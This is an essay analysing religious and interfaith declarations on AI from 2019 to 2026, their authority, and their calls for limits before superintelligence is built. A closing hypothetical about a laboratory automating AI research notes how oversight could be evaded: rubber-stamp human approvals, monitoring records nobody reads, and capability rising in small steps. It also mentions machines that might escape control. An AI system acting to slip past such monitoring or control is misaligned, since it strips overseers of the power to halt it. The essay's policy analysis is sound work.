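# Religious Declarations on Artificial Intelligence and the Case for Agreeing Moral Limits Before It Is Built

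## Who has spoken, and with what authority

In October 2025, Jewish and Christian leaders at a summit in Rome signed a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence. They wrote that nobody should build superintelligence before "we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public", as quoted in Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Religious declarations on artificial intelligence (AI) go back at least to 2019 and include an encyclical, open letters and interfaith appeals. The evangelical statement of 2019, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), mostly offered a framework for using AI. The Rome signers and several other groups in 2025 asked whether anyone should build the most powerful systems in the first place.

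These texts differ greatly in authority and are easy to confuse. Three are named after Rome, but none of those three is a teaching document of the Catholic Church. Organisations that are not churches arranged several of the others.

### Superintelligence, alignment and social doctrine

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks, though the wording varies between texts. The signers of the Joint Statement meant AI "that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because chess is a single task. A system that surpassed the best specialists in most mental work would qualify even if it still failed at some things a child can do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, applies the same test in its own Statement on Superintelligence,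 according to its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

Other definitions are looser. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) distinguishes artificial general intelligence, a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, from a superintelligence that would surpass human intellectual capacities, and treats both as hypothetical. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal of September 2025, uses the word for "agentic" technologies, roughly systems that act by themselves towards a goal, with the potential to surpass human intelligence. These texts may therefore not all refer to the same kind of system.

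Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend. Researchers treat it largely as a technical problem. Leo XIV (2026) writes of "so-called" alignment in *Magnifica Humanitas* because a company could align a system perfectly with a moral vision that nobody outside the company had discussed.

Catholic social doctrine is the body of papal and conciliar teaching on society, the economy and politics. It begins with *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on the conflict between capital and labour. Leo XIV notes that Pius XII coined the doctrine's name only in 1950. Its principles include the common good, meaning the social conditions that let all persons and groups flourish, and subsidiarity, which leaves a decision with the smallest community able to make it well.

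### The declarations in order

| Date | Text | Issuer or organiser | Signatories | Addressees | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2019 | Evangelical Statement of Principles | Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (Southern Baptist) | About 65 evangelical leaders at first | Chiefly the church | Religious |
| 28 February 2020 | Rome Call for AI Ethics | Pontifical Academy for Life | The Academy, Microsoft, IBM, a UN agency, the Italian government | Organisations, governments, institutions | Mixed |
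| 10 July 2024 | Rome Call, Hiroshima signing | The Academy with Japanese, Emirati and Israeli partners | Sixteen new signatories | As in 2020 | Religious signers of a mixed text |
| 28 January 2025 | *Antiqua et nova* | Two Vatican departments | Two cardinals | Parents, teachers, pastors, bishops; a wider public | Religious |
| 21 May 2025 | Letter to President Trump | Two evangelical ministers, with FLI's help | Evangelicals and other Christians | Donald Trump | Religious |
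| 12 September 2025 | *Fraternity in the Age of AI* | Roundtable at a Vatican-sponsored meeting | Experts, technology leaders and scholars of many faiths | Leo XIV, global leaders, people of good will | Mixed |
| 22 October 2025 | Rome Joint Statement | American Security Foundation | Jewish and Christian leaders, scholars and advocates | Companies, governments, people of faith | Religious |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | FLI | Scientists, public figures, some religious leaders | None named | Mixed |
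| 4 March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Coalition; FLI published the announcement | Conservative, progressive and civil-society groups | The "pro-human" movement | Mixed |
| 15 May 2026, published 25 May | Encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* | Leo XIV | The Pope alone | Catholics, all Christians, people of goodwill | Religious |
| 26 May 2026 | Athens summit, reaffirming the Joint Statement | American Security Foundation | Summit participants | Faith communities and AI developers | Religious |
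| 16 July 2026 | Rome Declaration | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | More than 200 laureates, academics and others | Humanity at large | Mixed |

The leaders probably signed the Joint Statement on Wednesday, 22 October. Deseret News (2025) had a photographer in the room, and the captions to his pictures place the ceremony at Rome's Chancellery Palace on that day. This is better evidence than the report in Christian Daily, which gives 23 October, probably the day the news went out. The Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington (EPPC, 2025) announced on the 23rd that its president, Ryan Anderson, and a fellow, Carter Snead, had signed, but its release did not give the date of the signing.

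### The conveners

The American Security Foundation paid for the Rome summit and, according to EPPC, organised both the summit and the statement. Its founder, Tyler Deaton, told Deseret News that atheists help fund it because they too want AI models that are neutral about faith. About forty people took part. The signers Christian Daily names include three evangelicals: Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals; Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition; and Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders. It also names two Jewish signers, Rabbi David Bashevkin of 18Forty and Micah Goodman, a fellow of the Shalom Hartman Institute in Jerusalem. Deseret News lists others who attended, including Father Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI, and Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Their attendance does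 not show that they signed the statement.

The same foundation organised the Athens summit of May 2026 (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, *With a Moral Compass AI Could Offer the Gift of Possibility*, 2026). According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, the participants reaffirmed the Joint Statement and launched Moral Compass, a programme to convene religious and technical communities, train leaders and measure AI systems against ethical and religious values. The association's account describes the statement by its five principles (accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good) and does not mention superintelligence. In his speech, Gong allowed that AI might match or surpass people at many cognitive tasks within two to five years, and argued that this made it necessary to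 test how fairly AI models portray religions (Church News, 2026). The reaffirmation covers the whole statement, including the sentence about superintelligence, but the published accounts suggest that the Athens participants were more occupied with the fair treatment of religion.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) backs another group of texts. It hosts the letter to President Trump, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), and Perrigo disclosed in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that FLI representatives had passed the letter to journalists. The lead signers were Moore, who had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, who had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. Counts of the other names vary. Fox News reported 18 signers and The Christian Post's *Evangelicals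 urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* about a dozen, while FLI's page, which still accepts signatures, lists 32. The later names include the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and a man who describes himself as "Christian and father".

FLI launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, although its website now dates the press release to March 2026. The varied signers include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Moore, Kim and Benanti also signed. The news list that accompanies Hardin's release also includes the Pro-Human principles of March 2026. A coalition from across the political spectrum announced these principles to define the goals of a "pro-human" movement.

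Perrigo saw the letter to Trump as a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety groups. A sceptic could go further and say that a campaign is using the clergy's reputation to promote its own concerns. The facts about hosting and publicity matter to anyone who counts these texts as purely religious initiatives, but they do not show that the signers lacked convictions of their own. Moore and Kim each gave reasons in their own names when they signed the FLI statement, and Kim wrote of "morally informed parameters", which sounds more like a pastor's concern than an engineer's.

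Other texts developed close to the Vatican but are not Vatican teaching. One of them, the Rome Call, began as an agreement between the Pontifical Academy for Life (a papal body for bioethics), Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government, according to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). Three days before the signing, the Vatican (2020) announced that the Call "is not an official text of the Academy". Jews and other Christians joined later. Justin Welby signed while Archbishop of Canterbury, according to Light of Truth's *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome call for AI ethics*. Yeshiva University's president, Ari Berman, credited an invitation from a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate in a statement published in Queens Jewish Link's *Multifaith alliance of global religious and technology leaders signals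 commitment*.

Religious participation widened most at the Hiroshima meeting. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counted eleven world religions and more than 150 participants, including Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders alongside Christians, Jews and Muslims. AFP's *Eastern faiths unite in push for ethical AI* (2024) also noted Sikh and Shinto groups. The Academy organised the meeting with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate's commission. Speakers for these partners included Shaykh Abdallah Bin Bayyah, who chairs the United Arab Emirates' council for fatwas (Islamic legal opinions), and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz. Besides the Call, the meeting produced a Hiroshima Addendum on generative AI, which Benanti presented, and a Hiroshima Appeal that urged the good use of AI and an end to all armed conflicts.

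*Fraternity in the Age of AI* names Pope Leo XIV first among its addressees, but he did not issue it. Its drafters, who described themselves as an independent roundtable, wrote the appeal to hand to him. They met in Rome during the World Meeting on Human Fraternity. The Fratelli Tutti Foundation organised the event, as one of the drafters recounts in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), and the Vatican sponsored it, according to RNS's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025).

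The Rome Declaration has similar origins. Its full title is *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), and it covers both AI and nuclear weapons. The Vatican hosted the assembly at Castel Gandolfo, and the participants signed the text in Rome's city hall. Catholic University reports that a foundation under Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi ran the programme and that one of the university's scholars, Cusimano Love, chaired a drafting group. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes the gathering as an explicit outgrowth of Leo XIV's encyclical. But according to IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026), the people who adopted the declaration included former heads of state, scientists and human rights defenders as well as religious leaders. It therefore expresses an agreement among them and not the doctrine of any church.

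Religious leaders have also spoken on narrower questions. In November 2025 many rabbis and some Christians signed a letter, published by the American advocacy group ARI (2025), on the preemption (overriding) of state AI laws by federal law. In April 2026 faith leaders asked Congress to limit AI weapons, Axios (2026) reported. A few weeks later representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, met clergy in New York for a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable organised by the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, according to AP (2026).

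### What each kind of text can bind

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Catholic Church. It ranks high among his ordinary acts of teaching, and the Church expects Catholics to give it serious assent, though popes very rarely use one to define a doctrine infallibly. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that Leo XIV signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, a date that presents it as a successor to that earlier encyclical.

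Leo XIV distinguishes what the Church teaches from what it leaves open. He calls social doctrine a "living corpus of truth" that supplies principles for thought and criteria for judgment, but says it is not a handbook of norms or technical solutions. He repeats Pope Francis's remark that on many specific questions the Church does not claim to offer "a definitive opinion", and he warns that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date.

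A Catholic engineer at an AI company who accepts the encyclical cannot treat equal human dignity as one opinion among several. But to decide whether her company should halt a particular training run, she has to apply the encyclical's criteria using technical facts and her own judgment. The Pope's authority therefore applies more to the premises of an argument for limits than to exactly where those limits should be.

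The encyclical has no binding authority outside the Catholic Church. Leo XIV addresses it to all Christians and "all men and women of goodwill", a practice he traces to John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris*, and he writes that the Church claims no monopoly on truth. Muslims or atheists have reason to heed him only to the extent that they find his reasoning persuasive or respect the moral record of the papacy.

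*Antiqua et nova* ranks lower. The heads of two dicasteries, or Vatican departments, signed it, and Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, according to USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. The doctrinal dicastery usually issues notes to correct errors or restate contested truths of faith and morals, but *AI and the Vatican* points out that this one offers the Church's experience as a contribution to a wider discussion. It is written primarily for the people who hand on the faith.

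Protestant bodies have no equivalent of a papal letter. A denomination can adopt a text through its own procedures, and the text then represents its members in the sense that their representatives approved it. The evangelical statement of 2019 only partly fits that description, because its endorsements did not amount to a denominational vote. An agency of the Southern Baptist Convention released it, and the Convention's president, J. D. Greear, endorsed it, as did theologians such as Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. Southern Baptist congregations also govern themselves, so even a formal resolution would only be advisory. Michael Paulus, a scholar of information studies at Seattle Pacific University, told Christianity Today that he wished the statement were more theologically diverse, which suggests that its claim to represent Protestants in general was limited.

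A joint statement binds only the people who sign it. Some sign for an institution, as Kristine Torjesen did when she signed the Rome text on behalf of BioLogos, the organisation for faith and science that she leads. Others hold an office that gives their signature weight, but they do not commit the institution they serve. Benanti advises the Pope on AI, but his signature on FLI's statement does not make the prohibition papal policy. Signers do take on an obligation to be consistent. Moore told the President in May 2025 that America must win the AI race, though not at any cost, and by the end of October he had signed two texts against building superintelligence before certain conditions are met. He may well have a way to reconcile these positions, and he can reasonably expect people to ask what it is.

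The signatures on the Rome Call show that leaders from traditions with very different theologies could accept the same words. They do not make the Call "representative of most people on the planet", as the Vatican's release on Hiroshima claimed. The Vatican based this claim on the fact that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition and that leaders of all major religions had signed. The Rome signers likewise appealed to more than six billion people of faith. These figures count adherents, very few of whom had read the Call, let alone chosen the signatories to speak for them on technology.

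The 2025 texts are not all independent of one another. Moore signed the letter to Trump, the Joint Statement and the FLI statement, and Kim signed the last two. The Fraternity appeal and the FLI statement both require, in the same words, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" before development proceeds, and both add a condition about the public. Either the drafters shared a text or one group borrowed from another, and the dates alone cannot show who wrote the phrase first. Someone who cites all three autumn texts as separate religious judgments would be counting some of the same people and sentences more than once.

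The widest range of faiths has backed "algorethics", the practice of building ethics into AI from the design stage. Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim and other leaders endorsed it when they signed the Rome Call in Hiroshima, more than a year before the Rome summit. Their signatures do not show whether they support or oppose a ban on superintelligence. The Joint Statement's signers, who called for such a ban, spoke as Jews and Christians.

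## What it means to set a limit before development

The ban in the Joint Statement is a prior limit, a moral or legal limit meant to apply before anyone builds a system. Limits on use apply to people who already have the system, as when a hospital requires a doctor to check every diagnosis that an AI program suggests. A legislature would set a prior limit if it forbade companies to train that program until a regulator had approved the plan, in which case the program might never exist.

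Religious leaders have made at least five different demands for restraint, several of which would not ban any development. A person can accept one and reject another without inconsistency, so it helps to know which demand a text contains.

### Five demands

Limits on use allow the technology but restrict what people do with it. Leo XIV asked for such limits on 30 October 2026, when he called for human oversight of all decisions affecting "human life, freedom, and the use of force" and encouraged states to take steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). Such a ban would prohibit one application entirely without restricting the underlying techniques, so a company could still improve the image recognition that these weapons share with medical scanners. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly also limited use when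 it declared that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

A design requirement governs how something is built, as fire regulations govern where a building's exits must go. Peter Prove, who directs the World Council of Churches' international affairs commission, wrote that artificial general intelligence should have been developed in "the equivalent of a level 4 biohazard facility", according to Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups*. Such laboratories handle pathogens such as Ebola. His demand concerns the conditions of the work more than the finished product, but researchers who met it could still continue.

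A slower pace postpones things without ruling any out. People who ask for it need to say whether they mean adoption or development, because the two can move at different speeds. Schools might take ten years to admit AI tutors while laboratories train new models every few months. In paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV asks for slower adoption of AI. A slowdown in development is a larger demand, and Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two Catholic specialists thought AI leaders' recent calls for one were worth heeding.

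A conditional prohibition forbids building something until stated conditions hold. Governments commonly apply one to nuclear power stations, which a company may not start building until it has a licence. A six-month moratorium is different because it ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything by then.

A permanent ban has no condition that would lift it. The states that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 agreed never to develop such weapons, and no proof of safe handling would release them. People who want superintelligence banned permanently and people who want it banned for now can sign the same petition, but they would disagree once a laboratory produced convincing evidence of safety. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports an American poll in which 30 percent of adults said that nobody should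 ever develop superhuman AI, and a further 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. The press release by Hardin says that 64 percent believe development should wait for scientific agreement. That figure is the sum of the two groups, so it probably includes many people who would still oppose development after scientists agreed.

### What the texts ask for

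| Text | Operative words | Kind of demand | What would satisfy or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to President Trump, May 2025 | Build tools "rapidly", but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" | Implied conditional prohibition, with a faster pace for tools | Someone learning how to control such machines |
| Rome Joint Statement, October 2025 | "we must not develop superintelligence until we agree" on three conditions | Conditional prohibition | Agreement that it is safe, controllable and publicly desired |
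| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold | Conditional prohibition | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* 106, May 2026 | A slower pace in adopting AI | Slower pace | Time for moral guardrails to develop, as Ecumenical News reads it |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* 109, May 2026 | Justice must shape design "from the outset" | Requirement on design | Nothing ends it; the duty continues |
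| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | No "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without means to monitor and halt it | Conditional prohibition on a process, with a call for a coordinated slowdown | Working means of monitoring and halting |

The Joint Statement calls its rule a "collective moral red line". A red line usually marks something one never does, but this one applies only "until" three conditions are met. The next sentence, as Christian Daily quotes it, suggests a permanent ban: "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity." The statement has just described superintelligence as AI that moves "beyond tools". If superintelligence can never be a tool, it could not serve humanity however safe or popular it became, and the ban would be permanent despite its conditions. If a controllable superintelligence still counts as a tool, the sentences are consistent. The second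 reading is fairer to the signers, because the first implies that they listed three conditions for something they would never have allowed.

FLI's Statement uses a more legal word, "prohibition". Authorities impose and lift prohibitions, whereas "we must not" can bind a person's conscience even where there is no law. The quotations Hardin collected show that signers understand the prohibition in different ways. Yoshua Bengio wrote about what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he evidently hopes it will be built. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" that humans could by definition neither understand nor control, which is an argument for never building it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

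Russell's description fits only half of the Statement, because the prohibition would remain in force even if a company installed every safety measure that scientists asked for but failed to win over the public. The title *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger and fellow signer thezvi, is closer to the text.

The prohibition in the letter to President Trump depends on the clause "that nobody knows how to control", as Perrigo quotes it. The objection would lapse once somebody did know, and the letter has no condition about the public. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez also did not ask the President to prohibit anything. NewsBusters' *‘Divine Providence’ Ordained Trump to Guide and Constrain AI, Faith Leaders Say* (2025) lists four recommendations, none of which would stop a company from training a model: to convene an advisory council, to consider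 what AI should do as well as what it can do, to keep the technology from "nefarious actors", and to involve people whose main concern is not commercial.

Moore told The Christian Post that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". The two attitudes are compatible if they apply to different things. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a strategy of delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Moore and Rodriguez similarly wanted tools to cure diseases built now, and machines that might escape control built later or never. Their plan is harder to carry out if the same research produces both.

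Leo XIV's encyclical asks for justice in design and patience in adoption. According to ICLRS's *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (2026), paragraph 109 applies the principles of social doctrine to AI: the common good requires people to name "the new monopolies of AI", subsidiarity protects the ability of communities "to make choices and corrections", and solidarity means recognising the often exploited workers behind algorithmic systems. Communities need this ability while the choices are still open, because later oversight would not provide it. In paragraph 110, Leo speaks of "disarming" AI, meaning freeing it from a logic of competition. Paragraph 111 addresses developers, and ICLRS observes that it uses the language of vocation, not regulation. The encyclical has no counterpart to the Joint Statement's red line.

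In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV came nearer to setting a limit on AI before its development. He said that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" AI's applications, though this covers only uses of the technology. He also wrote, in a post that NDTV's *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision* (2026) reproduces, that a reliable system serving the human person is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". This ranking could guide an engineer choosing between the two kinds of system, but it does not forbid the worse one.

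In the same address, Leo asked for institutions in which people could challenge decisions about "the development and use of AI", according to Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*. If these institutions could overturn a decision to develop a system, they could set a limit before development. Leo's request therefore allows for such a limit but doesn't specify what it should be. FLI co-sponsored the meeting where he spoke, but the news reports of his address don't mention him endorsing FLI's prohibition.

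### The argument for acting early

The case for prior limits draws on the encyclical for its starting point and on the 2025 declarations for its conclusion. It has four steps:

1. Tools embody the choices of the people who make them.
2. Limits on use therefore come too late for some harms.
3. Some of those harms cannot be undone.
4. So limits must reach the design of a system, or the decision to build it.

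Leo XIV argues for the first step in paragraphs 9 and 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Tech Policy Press' *Can the Pope's Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance* comments on paragraph 9, explaining that no technology is neutral, since its designers, its financial backers, its regulators and its users all leave their mark on it. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible. Parents can set a time limit, and a legislature can exclude children, but every adult who uses the chatbot will still be talking to a program whose makers put the length of a conversation ahead of its quality.

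However, that list rightly includes users as well as designers and financiers. The same general-purpose model can help a pastor draft a sermon and a criminal draft a fraudulent email, though its makers chose neither purpose. The claim that tools embody choices therefore supports limits on use as well as on design, and it does not show that the designers' choices always matter most.

The second step of the argument need only claim that some harms must be prevented before a system is built. A bank might score loan applicants with a model that gives no reasons for its scores. If the law then requires a loan officer to review every refusal, the officer has no reasoning to review, so the remedy had to come when the engineers chose the model. The New York Academy of Sciences' *Critique of Magnifica Humanitas Part 3* makes the general point that the way a system is built determines "what kinds of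 human judgment remain meaningful within it". Other harms can be limited after a system is built. A city can deal quite well with police use of facial recognition at demonstrations by forbidding it, whatever the software's designers intended.

There is also a shorter argument for the second step. Some harms could happen while the laboratory is still training or testing the system, when a rule about use would not yet apply. Prove's comparison with a biohazard facility depends on this possibility, since a virus can escape from a laboratory that never meant to release it.

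Some harms are easier to undo than others. Those in Hardin's release range from economic displacement and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. Governments can retrain and compensate displaced workers, though they often do so late and badly. Countries have recovered lost civil liberties, though with great hardship. Because extinction cannot be undone, the third step is strongest for the harm whose probability people dispute most, and weaker for harms that are easier to observe. A less speculative example of irreversibility is the publication of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), because the developer cannot recall the copies.

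The two options joined by "or" in the conclusion are far apart. If harms come from bad design, the natural remedy is better design, and someone could accept all four steps and go no further than paragraph 109 of the encyclical. The Tech Policy Press commentary more or less does this, arguing that after-the-fact correction will never be enough but that the primary choice is not between "yes" and "no" to technology. The Joint Statement's ban requires the further premise that nobody at present knows a design that would prevent the harm. Moore and Rodriguez said so in their letter, and Bengio implied it when he wrote that scientists must first determine how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

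This added premise is a claim about the state of engineering that a discovery could make false, so it supports a conditional prohibition. A permanent ban would need a different premise, either that no safe design is possible or that building such a machine is wrong however safe it is.

The argument also assumes that people can choose how technology develops. If technology developed by its own logic, a limit set in advance would be little more than a protest. Leo XIV insists that the future of AI is "not pre-determined", and historians of technology have found some support for this view. Thomas P. Hughes argued that societies shape a young technology more than it shapes them, and that this gradually reverses as the technology matures. If he was right, people have the most freedom to set limits early in a technology's development, when they also know the least about it.

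### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge of the University of Aston described this as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. Later they can see the effects, but by then the technology is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1900 could have kept cars off their streets with little trouble if they had known about smog and motorway suburbs. By 1970 they knew about both, but cars were much harder to keep out because millions of people lived in those suburbs.

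The later stage of this story supports religious leaders who want to act early, but the earlier stage counts against them. If nobody can know the effects of superintelligence before it exists, then people who ban it do not know what they are giving up. Moore made a version of this objection when he told The Christian Post that America had stopped building nuclear power for 30 years because of "bad, paranoid policy". His history is rough, since utilities kept opening reactors they had already begun, and high costs as well as fear deterred new orders. But he was right that a limit can become entrenched too. Regulators form habits, competing industries grow under the rule's protection, and nobody is allowed to gather evidence that might overturn it.

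A conditional prohibition is partly a response to ignorance, because it lapses when people learn enough, but it is not obvious how they would learn. The Joint Statement's signers wanted agreement that superintelligence "is" safe. Taken literally, this test is impossible to meet, because people can't examine a machine they are forbidden to build. FLI's wording, that it "will be done safely", is better because it requires only a forecast. Engineers can make such a forecast about a bridge and certify its design before construction because they understand steel and have seen many other bridges. Scientists would have to reach a comparable understanding of AI by studying weaker systems and developing theory, and they may be a long way off. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who chairs the science and security board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said when the Rome Declaration appeared that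 AI is "a technology we do not understand", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

Defenders of early limits can also reply that building wrongly is a worse mistake than waiting unnecessarily, because people who wait lose some years of benefits, while people who build wrongly may have no chance to correct the error. This reply is good when what is lost by waiting can be recovered, but it is weaker if patients die for want of a cure during the delay. How to weigh the two mistakes, and who bears the burden of proof, are questions about the duty to prevent harm in advance.

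Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be mistaken. Applied to AI, this would favour building in small steps and keeping the power to stop after each one. It is a reason against racing to superintelligence, but also against a blanket prohibition on approaching it. The declaration adopted by the Nobel laureates' assembly comes closest of the declarations to his view, because it permits a dangerous process provided people can watch it and halt it.

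### A laboratory that automates its research

Suppose a laboratory plans to train a system that it expects to do AI research without human help. The system would read the literature, propose experiments, write and run the code, and judge the results. It would be better at this work than anyone on the staff, but mediocre at diagnosing illness or arguing a case in court. Once it is trained, the managers intend to have it design its successor. The case is plausible. The Arms Control Association reports that on 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that they "could be close to automating AI research".

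The training run looks permissible under the Joint Statement, because research in one field, however many skills it takes, hardly amounts to "most cognitive tasks". The signers also called for independent evaluation of AI systems, so they would presumably want outsiders to examine this system.

It is harder to say when the limit applies to the successor. If the managers expect a few rounds of automated research to end in superintelligence, starting the first round may count as developing it. "Develop" can mean training one particular system or pursuing a programme that leads to that system. The signers wrote of companies that "race to develop" such AI, which suggests that they meant the programme. On that reading, the laboratory must stop before it puts the research system to work. If "develop" covers only the final training run, the laboratory may continue until the research system is about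 to build the forbidden successor, and by then there may be no human in the process to stop it.

FLI's Statement is equally unclear about what counts as development, but its wording has one advantage. Scientists must agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", and "done" refers to the building as well as the result. A laboratory that handed the building over to a machine would therefore have to convince scientists that the handover was safe too. But this requirement applies only if the prohibition covers the laboratory's work, and it is unclear whether the prohibition covers a system that falls short of superintelligence but could produce one.

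The evangelical letter fits the example better, because Moore and Rodriguez described the machines they feared by their autonomy and the lack of control over them, as well as their intelligence. The laboratory's system is autonomous by design, but it is "smarter-than-human" only if superiority in a single field is enough. The managers would no doubt claim to know how to control it, their critics would disagree, and the letter gives no way to decide who is right. The letter also gives the managers a reason to go ahead, because Moore and Rodriguez told the President that America must win the AI race, and automating research would be one of the fastest ways to win. The advisory council they proposed could discuss the plan but not stop it.

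*Magnifica Humanitas* contains no rule that names this plan. A slower pace of adoption would affect how quickly hospitals and ministries took up the laboratory's products, but it is doubtful that it would affect a laboratory using its own system internally. Paragraph 109 is more demanding, because the managers would have to consider, before training begins, who stands to gain from automated research, which communities could still correct its results, and whose poorly paid labour went into the training data. A company that automated its research well ahead of everyone else might well be one of the monopolies that Leo wants named. The managers could take all of this seriously, change the design and then proceed. Leo's October remark about unforeseeable consequences is a stronger objection to the plan, since it is very hard to foresee what a system will do when it designs its own successors.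 However, he was expressing a preference and left the decision to others.

The Rome Declaration is the only one of these texts that deals with the case directly. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, which then make further improvements. The assembly declared that no organisation should initiate this process in fully automated form, and no government should permit it, without the means to monitor and if necessary halt the systems. The laboratory may therefore train its research system, but may not set it to work on a successor until it can follow what is happening and stop it. Once it can, it needs no approval from the public. The laboratory might avoid the words "fully-automated" by having an employee approve each new design with a click, without adding any real supervision, and its "means to monitor" might be records that nobody has time to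 read.

### Who decides that a system has crossed the line

Much of the trouble in the example comes from uncertainty about what counts as superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used two definitions. Its press release uses the same phrase as the Joint Statement, "most cognitive tasks", while the context note to its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". If a system beat the best human at 60 tasks on a list of 100, the prohibition would apply under the press release's definition, but the laboratory could carry on under the note's. The result also depends on which tasks are listed, because a system will score differently on a list full of mathematics than on one full of negotiation and teaching.

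Official language has made the word "superintelligence" even less useful. Silverman reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. In a federal document, the term can now refer to a program that sorts tax forms. The order does not change the law or what companies call their products, but a church that goes to Washington to call for a ban on "superintelligence" will have to define the term each time.

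None of the texts names anyone to apply the definition. The Joint Statement uses the words "we agree", and FLI refers to "broad scientific consensus" without specifying which scientists count or how many dissenters would break the consensus. Developers know most about their own systems but have the most to lose from an unfavourable verdict. Governments could enforce a verdict, but some of them want their own companies to win. Outside evaluators have less of a stake but depend on the developers for access. Leo XIV told his audience in October that the ethical principles are already known and that the world lacks the institutions to apply them. He was not discussing the 2025 declarations, but he seems to have identified the gap in them accurately.

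A further difficulty is that a limit set before development has to rest on a prediction. The surest way to find out whether a system is superintelligent is to build and test it, but by then the laboratory has already broken the limit. If the prediction is wrong, a laboratory might stop a run that would have produced nothing remarkable, or build a superintelligent system in a run that it honestly expected to be routine. It would be reasonable to blame managers for not trying to foresee such a result, but harsh to blame them if no competent person could have foreseen it.

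Capability also tends to rise in steps. Suppose the laboratory's first system does a quarter of the research work, the next does half, and the one after that does nine-tenths. No single step looks like the development of superintelligence, so managers who ask at each stage whether this is the forbidden one can truthfully answer "no" until it is too late for the limit to work. "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories were among those best placed to know how far they had come, said only that they "could be close".

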